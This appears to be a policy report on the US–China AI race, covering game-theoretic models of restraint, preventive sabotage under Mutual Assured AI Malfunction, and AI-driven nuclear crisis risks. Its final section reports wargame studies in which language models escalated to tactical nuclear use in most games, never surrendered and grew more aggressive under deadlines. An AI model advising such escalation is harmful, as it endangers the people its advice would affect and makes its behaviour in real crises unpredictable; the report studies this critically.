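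| **United States holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **United States races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. Both sides holding back is a stable outcome, and so is both sides racing, because in either case neither side gains by switching alone. Which outcome occurs depends on what each side expects the other to do.

The payoffs also determine how much trust is needed. If p is the chance that China holds back, the United States has an expected payoff of 10p from holding back and 2p + (1 − p) from racing. Holding back is better if p is above about 11 per cent. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, p would have to be above 50 per cent. So the more both sides have to lose from a race, the less certain each needs to be that the other will hold back, and inspections could work even if they were far from perfect.

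Katzke and Futerman also expect inspections to be fairly easy, because a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres and would look different from civilian AI. Large data centres are hard to hide, but the same models can serve customers and speed up research, so inspectors would struggle to tell where civilian work ended.

### RAND's model of when restraint becomes stable

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) show how one game can turn into the other in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study for the American research organisation RAND. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can replace human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. In their model, two countries simultaneously choose between a baseline pace and a faster one that neglects safety. Exactly one country develops AGI, but the other still gains something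 because it can adopt the technology later.

Restraint becomes stable once the expected harm from dangerous AGI exceeds the advantage of being first. In a simplified example with invented numbers, AGI is worth 10 to the country that develops it first and 4 to the other. Countries moving at the same pace are equally likely to be first, while a country that accelerates alone is certain to be first. Building AGI at the faster pace brings expected harm to both countries. The table gives the American payoffs for two levels of that harm.

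| Who accelerates | Cost of 2 | Cost of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 7 | 7 |
| Only the United States | 8 | 6 |
| Only China | 2 | 0 |
| Both | 5 | 3 |

Accelerating alone adds 3 to a country's expected prize, so mutual restraint is stable only when accelerating also causes a loss of more than 3. When the loss is 2, accelerating is better whatever the rival does, as in the prisoner's dilemma. When the loss is 4, accelerating against a cautious China lowers the American payoff from 7 to 6, so mutual restraint is stable.

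Restraint is still not guaranteed. If China accelerates, the United States gains 3 by accelerating too, whether the harm is 2 or 4. Abraham and colleagues also find that countries may keep accelerating even when the danger outweighs the prize.

### Tan's argument that a bigger catastrophe does not deter

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, starts from a race that is already under way, and concludes that the size of a shared catastrophe has no effect on the decision to deploy AGI. The argument needs five quantities:

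- V is the value of AGI.
- π is the probability that it turns out safe.
- D is what a catastrophe would cost each country.
- I is the cost of deploying.
- S is the loser's share of the value, which Tan expects to be close to zero.

The country that deploys first can expect a payoff of

(1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

A country that waits while its rival deploys can expect

SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected cost of catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is in both formulas, because an uncontrolled AI harms both countries whoever built it. Subtract the payoff for waiting from the payoff for deploying, and it cancels:

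(1 − 2S)πV − I

Deploying therefore beats waiting whenever V is above I / ((1 − 2S)π), however large D is.

Suppose AGI is worth 20, has an 80 per cent chance of being safe and costs 10 to deploy, and the loser gets nothing. Deploying beats waiting whenever AGI is worth more than 12.5. The table shows what happens as the catastrophe gets worse.

| Cost of catastrophe to each country | Payoff from deploying | Payoff from waiting | Gain from deploying | Value above which deploying has a positive payoff |
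|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 12.5 |
| 100 | −14 | −20 | 6 | 37.5 |
| 1,000 | −194 | −200 | 6 | 262.5 |

If the damage from a catastrophe is set at 100, a country will deploy AGI worth between 12.5 and 37.5 even though it expects to end up worse off than if nobody had deployed it. Tan calls this range the "suicide region", and it widens as the catastrophe gets worse. A planner who cared about both countries would count the damage to each, and so would wait until AGI was worth 62.5.

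Tan also predicts that a limited disaster would not slow the race, because it would only raise people's estimate of D. This goes too far, because a disaster could also change their estimate of π, which doesn't cancel. If it convinced both countries that AGI had only a 40 per cent chance of being safe, deploying would beat waiting only if AGI were worth more than 25, so a country with AGI worth 20 would wait. That effect disappears if AGI is valuable enough. If it is worth 1,000, deploying beats waiting even with a 2 per cent chance of safety.

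Fear of catastrophe can speed up the race if each side trusts its own safety work more than its rival's. Suppose a country thinks its AGI has an 80 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's has a 70 per cent chance. If the harm from a catastrophe is set at 100, the country's gain from deploying first rises from 6 to 16. If the harm is set at 1,000, the gain rises to 106. Tan sees this reasoning in Amodei, Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman, who have all justified building powerful AI partly by the danger of leaving it to others.

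### Why nuclear deterrence works differently

Nuclear weapons can also kill people on both sides, yet the prospect of catastrophe has deterred nuclear powers from attacking each other. According to Tan, this is because a country that doesn't strike first can expect to survive as long as its rival doesn't either. Waiting then has a payoff of about zero, so the harm from a catastrophe lowers only the payoff of attacking and doesn't cancel out when the two choices are compared.

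With the same numbers as before, and π now meaning the chance that a first strike destroys the enemy's whole arsenal, attacking would be worthwhile only if the prize were worth more than 37.5. If the harm from a nuclear war were 1,000 instead of 100, the prize would have to be worth more than 262.5. If the strike had only a 5 per cent chance of success, the prize would have to be worth more than 2,100 even with the harm at 100. In Tan's AI race, waiting does not avoid the danger as it can in the nuclear case, because the rival is about to deploy the same dangerous technology anyway.

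### Tan's remedies: liability and prize-sharing

The first remedy is a penalty that falls only on the country or company that deploys AGI. Each country or company would have to hand over a large deposit beforehand, and would lose it if it deployed AGI without an independent safety certificate. A deposit of 50 would raise the value at which deploying beats waiting from 12.5 to 25. Matching the planner's threshold of 62.5 would take a deposit of 200, twice what each country would lose in the catastrophe.

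Tan accepts that nobody could put up twice the cost of global ruin, but smaller deposits would still help, especially against disasters that people survive. The equation may also overstate the amount needed, because it counts the deposit as lost only if the AI proves unsafe. Under Tan's proposal, anyone who deploys without a certificate loses it for certain, in which case a deposit of 40 would be enough. Collecting the money is the bigger problem, since a government can demand a deposit from a company but nobody can demand one from China or the United States.

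The other remedy is to share the prize. In the example, promising the loser 40 per cent of the value would raise the threshold to 62.5, and an equal split would remove the incentive to be first. But the winner would have to keep this promise after gaining the power to break it. Sharing therefore works best when nobody expects the winner to gain a decisive advantage, which is also when the race is least dangerous.

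### The case that self-interest could lead to a moratorium

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that a moratorium on superintelligence could be in each country's own interest. Two of its seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban, but anyone can check the model.

Each country can race or pause. If it races and wins, there is a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. Pausing makes its AI completely safe but slower to arrive. A safe win is worth 1, and a safe loss is worth 0 if the winner takes everything. A catastrophe is worth −C to both countries, so C measures how much worse a catastrophe is than total defeat.

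The model has four possible outcomes. Both countries race if C is low, and both pause if it is high. In between, they may face a trust dilemma, in which each would pause if it expected the other to. The fourth outcome occurs when one country is well ahead. The leader pauses, and the other country takes the opportunity to race.

The formulas give these thresholds for two evenly matched countries:

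| Assumptions | Both race if C is below | Trust dilemma | Both pause if C is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, little uncertainty about the technology | 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | 8.9 |
| Loser keeps 30 per cent, little uncertainty | 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | 5.9 |
| Winner takes all, more uncertainty | 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | 2.2 |

Uncertainty favours restraint because racing then does less to improve a country's chance of winning.

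Roussel and colleagues argue that governments' estimates of C are rising. They cite warnings from AI researchers, opinion polls, President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety and the international summits that followed. This evidence is rather old. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 and has since resisted calls for more oversight, so growing public concern has not yet had much effect on American policy.

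The model also makes pausing look too attractive. In the model, a country that pauses can still win, and its superintelligence then carries no risk. During a real moratorium, nobody would get the benefits of superintelligence, and safety researchers might not work out how to make it safe before the moratorium ended.

### Which assumptions make the models disagree

| Model | If one country holds back, will its rival? | Does holding back reduce the danger? | What does the loser get? | Does a worse catastrophe favour restraint? |
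|---|---|---|---|---|
| Katzke and Futerman | Yes, if it trusts the other | Yes, if both do it | Nothing | Yes |
| Abraham and colleagues | Possibly | Yes, if both do it | Something | Yes |
| Tan | No | No | Almost nothing | No |
| Roussel and colleagues | Possibly | Yes, even if only one does it | Anything from nothing to an equal share | Yes |

Tan and RAND disagree mostly because Tan treats the rival's acceleration as given, whereas Abraham and colleagues at RAND let both countries choose. In the simplified RAND example, too, the harm from a catastrophe cancels once China has accelerated, so the United States gains 3 by accelerating, however large that harm is. Both models therefore imply that a country should race if its rival is certain to.

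In late 2026, that certainty didn't exist. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that no real race had started, because governments were investing little in the most advanced AI, researchers moved freely between companies and countries, and many of the best models were open-weight. OpenAI has since paused some training and Anthropic has delayed its next model, which they would be unlikely to have done if every week of waiting risked total defeat. But they stopped only briefly, when neither expected its rivals to gain a decisive advantage within weeks. Tan's model is about the last decision before deployment, so restraint that is rational now could be irrational by then.

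Tan similarly concludes that inspections would calm both sides while AGI was far off, but could set off a sprint if they showed that one side was about to succeed. Governments would therefore do better to reach an agreement early.

Whether waiting lowers the risk depends on what the rival does in the meantime. Tan assumes that AGI gets safer the longer researchers work on it, but a country that waits alone gains nothing from this, because its rival deploys at once. If both waited until the chance of safety rose from 80 to 95 per cent, each country's expected loss from a catastrophe with a loss of 100 would fall from 20 to 5. Roussel and colleagues are more optimistic about waiting alone. In their model, a country that pauses while an equally matched rival races still has an 18 per cent chance of winning, and so of preventing the catastrophe. If C is large enough, the country therefore pauses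 whatever its rival does. Their optimism seems hard to justify if the rival is only months from success.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a later RAND study, adds risks that build up along the way, such as misuse and the spread of dangerous AI. These risks could create conditions for cooperation, because they would give countries a reason to slow down well before the final decision.

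Whether the loser gets nothing affects all the models, and Fearon's argument challenges this assumption more directly than the others. If the loser keeps its nuclear deterrent and adopts AI a year later, it loses money and influence but survives as an independent state. That makes the prize for coming first smaller and restraint easier.

The models' results also depend on how much worse extinction is than defeat. Katzke and Futerman imagine that the American government sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if America doesn't. If the government considers Chinese domination as bad as extinction, it will build, because 10 per cent is less than 20. If it considers extinction more than twice as bad, it will hold back. Citizens might well choose differently from a leader who would lose power either way.

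### What the models leave out

All these models have two players, but the real race involves at least half a dozen serious companies and several interested governments. Tan notes that the harm from a catastrophe cancels out with any number of players. But trusting every rival gets harder as their number grows. If a country has five rivals and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of holding back, the chance that all of them do is only 59 per cent. Roussel and colleagues also expect more players to make a moratorium less likely.

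Companies have aims of their own. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments control the pace and can always speed up by moving resources away from safety. But in the United States, companies have mostly decided when to train and release models, and they compete with each other as well as with China. Even if Washington and Beijing trusted each other completely, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI would still have reasons to hurry. Bankruptcy also limits how much a company can lose, so it may accept risks that would be foolish for a country.

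**Domestic politics** can hurt leaders who make choices that are good for their country. Roussel and colleagues point to the four-year American presidential cycle, which rewards short-term decisions. A president who agreed to a slowdown could be blamed immediately for giving up the lead, while voters would never see the disaster it prevented.

Finally, a country can be **wrong about its own position**. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count planes or missiles, so both sides may believe they are ahead. Each can also believe it is behind, which could be dangerous. Suppose that in the moratorium model C is 2, the winner takes everything and there is little uncertainty about the technology. A country that thinks it is level with its rival would be willing to pause if the rival did. If it thought it had only a 10 per cent chance of winning at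 an equal pace, it would race unless C were above 3.7. An intelligence report that exaggerated the rival's lead could therefore start a race that neither country wanted.

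## Whether fear of a rival's AI could lead to sabotage or war

A country that is losing a race can speed up, make a deal, or attack the leader while it still has a chance of winning. This would be a preventive attack, which aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger even though the rival is not about to attack.

### The commitment problem

War destroys lives and wealth on both sides, so two governments that agree on how a war would probably end should both prefer a settlement that reflects that outcome. In his 1995 article "Rationalist explanations for war", the political scientist James Fearon explained why they might fight anyway. One reason is the commitment problem: a rising power can't credibly promise not to exploit its future strength. Its rival may consider today's terms fair and still attack, because it expects worse terms later and nobody can enforce the promise.

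Suppose two states dispute something worth 100, and each would lose 15 by going to war. One of them has a 50 per cent chance of winning now but expects only a 10 per cent chance in two years. Fighting now is worth 35 to it (50 minus 15). In two years, fighting will be worth 75 to its rival (90 minus 15), so the rival will reject any deal that leaves the weaker state more than 25. The weaker state therefore does better by attacking now than by waiting for a deal. The rival could offer more today, even territory, but could take it all back in two years.

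If each side's losses from war would be below 20, attacking now is better than even the most generous later deal. Between 20 and 50, the better choice depends on how much the rival will demand in that deal. Above 50, attacking is worse than giving up the whole prize.

The shift in power might also never happen. The table shows how likely the shift must be for attacking now to be better than waiting, assuming the two states split the prize equally if it doesn't happen.

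| Cost of war to each side | Value of attacking now | Chance of the shift needed if the rival will be generous | Chance needed if the rival will take all it can |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45 | 14% | 11% |
| 15 | 35 | 60% | 30% |
| 30 | 20 | Attacking never pays | 60% |
| 45 | 5 | Attacking never pays | 90% |

The harm from a nuclear war would far exceed 50, so on these numbers neither the United States nor China should attack the other. But losing is worth zero in the table. Leaders who expect defeat to destroy their state would accept much worse odds. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist writing in the Perry World House collection, cites Japan in 1941 as a case where strategic desperation led to a disastrous war.

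Governments have also held back. The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but did not. It did bomb Iran's nuclear sites in 2025, when Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

### How likely an attack over AI is by 2029

In the RAND working paper *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined three ways the prospect of AGI might lead to preventive war. They judged the probability of war to be low in absolute terms, and found that a state would be more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one.

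The state in the example above attacks because it is falling behind, but a state with a monopoly on AGI also faces a decline once its rivals catch up. It knows what the technology can do and may expect AGI to help it win with fewer losses, whereas a state trying to prevent a monopoly has to risk war over something that doesn't exist yet.

The newsletter Import AI concluded from a later version of the paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, that teaching policymakers how powerful AI could become might make an attack more likely.

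Roughly six conditions would all have to hold for the United States or China to openly attack the other's AI projects to stop them. The chances below are rough judgements, and each assumes that the conditions above it hold.

| Condition | Chance by the end of 2029 |
|---|---|
| Leaders become convinced that the rival's AI will soon threaten their state's survival | 25% |
| They realise this while an attack could still make a difference | 50% |
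| No promise or agreement reassures them | 70% |
| They expect an attack to set the rival back far enough | 40% |
| They think they can avoid ruinous retaliation | 20% |
| They see no better option, such as copying the rival's AI | 40% |

The first figure is low because few leaders talk about AI this way, although they could change their minds quickly if AI overtook human researchers in 2027 or 2028. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, predicts that China will watch American AI closely. It also says that influential people in China seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence.

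The last figure reflects China's success at following the United States closely. Mueller suggests that Beijing might be content to let the Americans get to AGI first if it expected to copy the technology and put it to better use. An attack would then destroy the technology Beijing hoped to copy.

Multiplying the six figures gives about 0.3 per cent. That is probably too low, because frightened leaders tend to convince themselves that the other conditions are met. If meeting the first three conditions doubled the chance of each of the last three, the result would be about 2 per cent, which is still low but large for a risk of war between nuclear powers.

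Covert sabotage is much more likely than war. It takes fewer resources, the victim may never prove who did it, and a government might try it even if it didn't think its survival was at stake. Mueller adds that attacks small enough to hide may also achieve less.

AI facilities could also become targets in a war that started over something else, such as Taiwan. In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States.

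### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. It rests on five premises:

1. A state that alone controlled superintelligence could dominate all the others, perhaps including nuclear powers.
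2. A state that built superintelligence and lost control of it would also endanger everyone, so rivals have reason to fear the project whether it succeeds or fails.
3. Rivals can discover such a project before it is complete.
4. They can disable it, because it needs huge data centres that are very hard to protect.
5. They would rather disable it than wait, and every government knows this.

If all five are true, trying for a monopoly is pointless, because rivals will wreck the attempt. Hendrycks and colleagues think this already describes relations between the leading AI powers. To make the standoff safer, they want governments to discuss in advance what would provoke which response, and to build large data centres far from cities and leave them unfortified. Inspections would help rivals tell a dangerous project from a data centre that only serves customers.

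The advice against fortification follows a Cold War precedent. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences, because a country that felt safe from retaliation might be tempted to strike first. Hendrycks and colleagues intend the standoff they propose to last only until states can better verify what others are doing.

### Why it differs from nuclear deterrence

Nuclear deterrence depends on retaliation, which is possible only if enough of the victim's weapons survive and the victim knows who attacked. Under MAIM, rivals instead sabotage an AI project before it is complete. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) stresses this difference in reply to several critics. A government can fear losing its AI project without knowing who would sabotage it, so MAIM doesn't require surviving weapons or proof of who attacked.

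The same difference weakens the threat. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, object that a state which stops its own project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well continue. Suppose a project costs 10, has a 30 per cent chance of surviving sabotage, and would win a prize worth 100 if it survived. Continuing is worth 20 on average (30 minus 10), while stopping is worth nothing. If failure also meant losing cities worth 1,000, as it could in a nuclear war, continuing would bring an average loss of 680.

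Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful without stopping every project, because a determined state would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow its research. The state would also reveal its intentions if it refused inspections despite repeated warnings. This is a reasonable defence of MAIM as a way to slow a race and learn about a rival, but that is a much more modest claim than the original proposal, which described a stable standoff.

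### Can rivals see the danger in time?

*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) raises the most damaging objection, which is that governments would probably watch chips and data centres, but a better algorithm can matter just as much and is far harder to see. For example, DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025. The Center for AI Safety funds AI Frontiers, which also published the reply by Hendrycks and Khoja.

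Governments could misjudge a rival's AI projects in either direction. If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud service, Washington might mistake this for a bid for superintelligence and sabotage it. Washington could also miss a real bid. If one in 20 large projects were a real bid, and an intelligence service flagged 90 per cent of the real bids and 10 per cent of the harmless projects, it would be right about 90 per cent of projects, but about two thirds of its alarms would be false.

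Either side could also attack first because it believes its rival, fearing a breakthrough, is about to attack. Spying to check on a rival's progress looks much like spying to steal its methods, so the checks could raise tensions.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race for superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is fair, but a policy of sabotaging dangerous projects gives governments more reason to act on a false alarm. Hendrycks and Khoja also expect the final stage, in which AI does all the research, to take months or years, which would leave rivals time to respond.

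The second point looks weaker after METR's assessment of Anthropic, because the range of plausible speed-ups remained wide even though the company cooperated. Such a speed-up needs no new buildings, so satellites would not reveal it. A rival that judged progress by the models on sale would notice it late, because Anthropic was using stronger ones internally.

Intelligence also goes out of date faster when progress speeds up. A three-month-old report is three months behind at the old pace of progress, but the equivalent of six months behind if the pace has doubled and eighteen if it has risen sixfold. A government might learn that a rival's project was dangerous only when it was too late to stop it.

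Foreign spies may see things that invited evaluators do not, and Hendrycks and Khoja describe security at most AI companies as remarkably lax. Rivals also learn from what is published. Anyone in Beijing could read that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace, but most of the evidence for it was redacted. This may be especially bad, because it gives a rival a reason to worry but little means of judging how much.

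The third premise is therefore only partly true. MAIM depends on rivals knowing both that a large project exists and how close it is to superintelligence, and they can know only the first.

### Where would the red line be?

A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that AI progress comes in small steps. Each step may seem too small to justify a war, so a rival could keep putting off its response until it was too late.

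Hendrycks and Khoja propose a red line at fully autonomous AI research, in which a large number of AIs design their successors without people. They add that red lines can work without being precise. For example, American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no country has tested exactly how destructive it would have to be.

But the automation of research is gradual, unlike a cyberattack that blacks out a country. If the share of research tasks that agents complete alone keeps rising, there may be no particular day on which research becomes fully autonomous. A company could also keep a few people nominally in charge and deny that its research was fully autonomous.

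A more practical red line would be one that inspectors could check, such as a training run above an agreed size without outside evaluators present. It would also cover some harmless projects and require the kind of agreement that Washington and Beijing have not yet reached.

### How much time would sabotage buy?

Wildeford and Delaney also doubt that sabotage would work for long, because a company can rebuild a data centre or move its training elsewhere. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that advanced hardware is scarce, so delays could last months or years, and that protecting everything would take a lot of time and money.

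Sabotage that delays a rival helps a close follower most. China is three to seven months behind, so a six-month delay to all the leading American companies could erase their lead. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are close to one another, so setting back one of them would mostly hand the lead to another American company. China would have to disrupt all three, perhaps repeatedly, and an operation that large would be much harder to hide.

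The United States has different incentives from China because it is already ahead in AI and has far more chips. Sabotage could extend its lead, but it could also convince Beijing that Washington was preparing to dominate China, and that fear might lead to war.

### How a strike could escalate

The victim of sabotage might retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US nuclear policy review left open a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack. China's leaders might therefore decide that American superintelligence is a smaller risk than nuclear war. If Washington expected this, it would ignore their threats of sabotage.

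Retaliating only against the attacker's AI projects might not deter an attack either. Rehman and colleagues observe that a state losing the race might gladly sacrifice its own weaker AI industry to destroy its rival's. To deter such a state, the leading state would have to threaten something more valuable, which makes escalation more likely.

Hendrycks and Khoja regard a bid for superintelligence as aggression and sabotage against it as self-defence. They expect opinion to change as governments understand the danger, and they think starting with mild responses would let each side signal its alarm before doing anything drastic. That could work if both sides agreed on what counted as mild, but each would probably see its own sabotage as a warning and its rival's as an attack.

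Rendall and colleagues found little sign that Beijing was racing for superintelligence, so building a policy around threats may also be premature. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience instead. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) emphasise resilience in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They argue that the United States should prepare to withstand attacks and sudden advances by its rivals, without depending on winning the race or slowing it. Such preparation would also give a country less reason to attack because of a rumour.

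### Signals that could reassure a rival

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) address the commitment problem by asking how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not threaten their survival even if AI gave it the power to do so. They don't assume that AI will give it that power, because rivals' fear of it alone could provoke an attack.

AI makes ordinary promises less convincing in two ways. Penalties that look large today may seem trivial to a country that AI has made enormously rich and powerful. Intentions can also change if a new president takes office or the current one finds domination more tempting once it becomes possible.

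| Signal | Example | Cost to the United States | Credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A promise that is costly to break | A public pledge, with a law giving Congress more say over first strikes | Low if it keeps the promise | Weak alone, since a dominant country has less to fear from a bad reputation |
| Spending it can't recover | Years of research on making AI respect other countries' sovereignty | Moderate | Very weak |
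| A deposit it loses if it attacks | AI chips in a country that could seize or destroy them | High | Better, if the deposit is large enough |
| Removing the ability to attack | Weapons that can fire only after an enemy attacks | Very high | Strongest in theory, but the technology is speculative and hard to verify |

A government can't prove that it will keep a promise not to dominate its rivals with AI by spending money it can't recover, although such spending usually shows that a government is serious. An aggressive government would also spend the money to avoid a preventive attack, and then use its new power anyway. A penalty for breaking the promise works better, but it has to exceed the gain from breaking it. If domination is worth 100 to an aggressive government, a penalty of 30 still leaves it 70 better off.

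The chip deposit is the most interesting of the stronger options because the United States could keep its promise and still use the chips remotely. But a country capable of dominating its rivals might also be able to take the chips back by force. Patell and Guest accept that it would be very hard to reassure a rival that was certain of American domination.

Real rivals are unlikely to be so certain, which makes modest signals more useful than they first appear. Suppose Chinese leaders see a 60 per cent chance that AI can give one country a decisive advantage, a 70 per cent chance that the United States will get it first, and an 80 per cent chance that the United States will then use it against them. Multiplied together, these give a 34 per cent chance of domination. In the earlier example, with a war cost of 15 and a rival that will take all it can, that is just above the 30 per cent threshold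 for attacking. If American signals reduced the last figure from 80 to 60 per cent, the chance of domination would fall to 25 per cent and China would do better to wait.

Companies can strengthen or undermine such signals. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's Go-playing system as evidence of American state power, although a private company had built it. Government signals can backfire too. If the Pentagon announced strict rules for weapons designed by AI, Beijing might conclude that such weapons were coming.

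Reassurance may only need to be temporary, because a rival might expect to catch up, find other ways to protect itself, or reach an agreement once inspectors have better tools. The United States could therefore leave its deposit in place for a fixed period after its AI reached some agreed level. If China needed two years to secure its nuclear forces or build comparable AI, then two years would be enough, because an American attack would be less tempting by then.

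## Military automation, cyberattacks and crises between nuclear powers

AI far short of superintelligence could also make an unplanned war between two nuclear powers more likely. The dangers that Rendall and colleagues describe arise when leaders have less time to decide, when both sides think they would win, or when a government stops trusting the systems that control its own weapons.

### Less time to decide

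A long-range missile takes about half an hour to fly between continents, so a leader who wants to fire back before it lands has only minutes to check that the attack is real. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more missiles. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds.

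Suppose a check takes three minutes and exposes 70 per cent of false alarms. In 12 minutes staff can run four independent checks, and fewer than one false alarm in 100 will get past them all. In three minutes they can run only one, and 30 in 100 will get through. AI can cut the time available by helping an enemy attack faster. It can also speed up the checks, and if each took 45 seconds, four would still fit into three minutes. But AI does not speed up some of the best checks, such as waiting for a second radar to pick up the missile or phoning the other government.

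Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's military wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before its opponents. American forces have long had similar aims, and when one side acts faster, the other has less time to respond. Liao expects commanders under wartime pressure to rely on AI recommendations unless governments decide in advance which decisions people must make.

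A government could go further and let software decide when to launch. Several countries have promised not to, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep to this. They point to the Soviet "dead hand", a system designed to retaliate even if an attack killed the leadership, and suggest that automation might appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground.

### When both sides expect to win

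In the earlier example, two states dispute something worth 100 and would each lose 15 in a war. If both think they have a 60 per cent chance of winning, each values war at 45, so they can split the 100 in a way both prefer to war. If both think they have a 70 per cent chance, each wants at least 55, and no split can satisfy them both. With these costs, a deal is possible only if the two estimates add up to no more than 130 per cent.

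The two governments could correct the mistake by sharing what they know, but AI makes this harder. A country can display its missiles, but if it shows a rival a hacking tool, the rival can repair the flaw that the tool exploits. Planning software could add to the problem if each army builds it on its own assumptions, because a software estimate of "70 per cent" looks more scientific than a general's intuition.

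If each side expected losses of 50 or more from a war, they could always find a deal, however confident they were of winning. Overconfidence is therefore most dangerous when leaders expect a short war without nuclear weapons, as they might over a blockade of Taiwan.

### Doubt about who controls the weapons

A nuclear power needs to know that its orders will reach its forces and that nobody else can give them. Rendall and colleagues warn that a country could enter a confrontation without knowing that a secret cyberattack had compromised its systems. Wrongly suspecting an intrusion may be just as dangerous, because a government may respond by moving its missiles out of their bases, raising their alert level or letting junior commanders fire without further orders. Each of these steps makes accidental use more likely and can look to other countries like preparation for an attack.

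Backup communication links offer less protection than their number suggests if they share the same weaknesses. If ten links each have an even chance of failing in an attack, and they fail independently, all ten will fail together in about one in 1,000 attacks. But if they run the same software, a single flaw could disable all ten at once. Detecting an intruder may not show whether the aim is spying or sabotage, because the access needed to read messages may also be enough to block them.

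### A hypothetical crisis in the Taiwan Strait

Liao complained to VOA that there were too few concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or worsen a war. Here is an invented one, set in 2028:

1. China announces that its coastguard will inspect every ship bound for Taiwan, and the United States sends warships to escort merchant vessels through. American planning software gives the escorts a 70 per cent chance of success. Chinese software gives the inspections a 70 per cent chance. Neither president sees a reason to back down.
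2. On the third day, Chinese technicians find strange code in a network that carries orders to a missile brigade, which has both nuclear and conventional missiles. They can't tell whether the code is for spying or sabotage, or whether it is American at all. Beijing sends the launchers out of their base and allows the brigade to fire its conventional missiles if it loses contact.
3. American satellites see the launchers leave. An AI warning system, trained mostly on peacetime exercises, puts the chance that China is about to attack the escorts at 80 per cent. It recommends destroying the launchers within 20 minutes, before they can hide.
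4. The president's advisers want to phone Beijing, but nobody can promise an answer in 20 minutes. The president orders a strike with conventional weapons. Some of the launchers it hits are carrying nuclear missiles.

Neither president wanted a war, and people made all the important decisions. The most damaging error was that the warning system's analysis left out the possibility that the Chinese were moving the launchers because they were frightened. An experienced officer might have thought of that, as Petrov thought about the number of missiles. The crisis would also have gone differently if the president had accepted losing track of the launchers for a few hours.

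### What language models do in wargames

Alarming evidence about AI advice comes from *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), in which Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear states. They played 21 games, six between each pair of models and one by each model against a copy of itself. On every turn, a model chose from actions ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. No model surrendered. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but became far more aggressive when it faced a deadline.

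*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had already reported similar results with older models. In each run, one model controlled eight fictional countries for 14 turns. All five models tested escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and a few runs ended in nuclear strikes.

Unlike those two experiments, *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared the models with people, using 214 national security experts and a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models and the human teams agreed on many points, but the models could be more aggressive, and their choices shifted with details of the scenario. The models also simulated disagreement badly. Telling a model that its team consisted of pacifists, or of aggressive sociopaths, made no significant difference to its choices.

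The 95 per cent figure is a poor estimate of how often AI would recommend nuclear weapons in a real crisis. Twenty-one games is a small sample, having many nuclear options on the ladder makes their use more likely, and a model may treat the exercise as fiction, where wars usually escalate. Newer models have also replaced the ones Payne tested. The sensitivity to deadlines and wording is more worrying, because it means an army could test an AI adviser thoroughly in peacetime and still not know how it would behave in a crisis.

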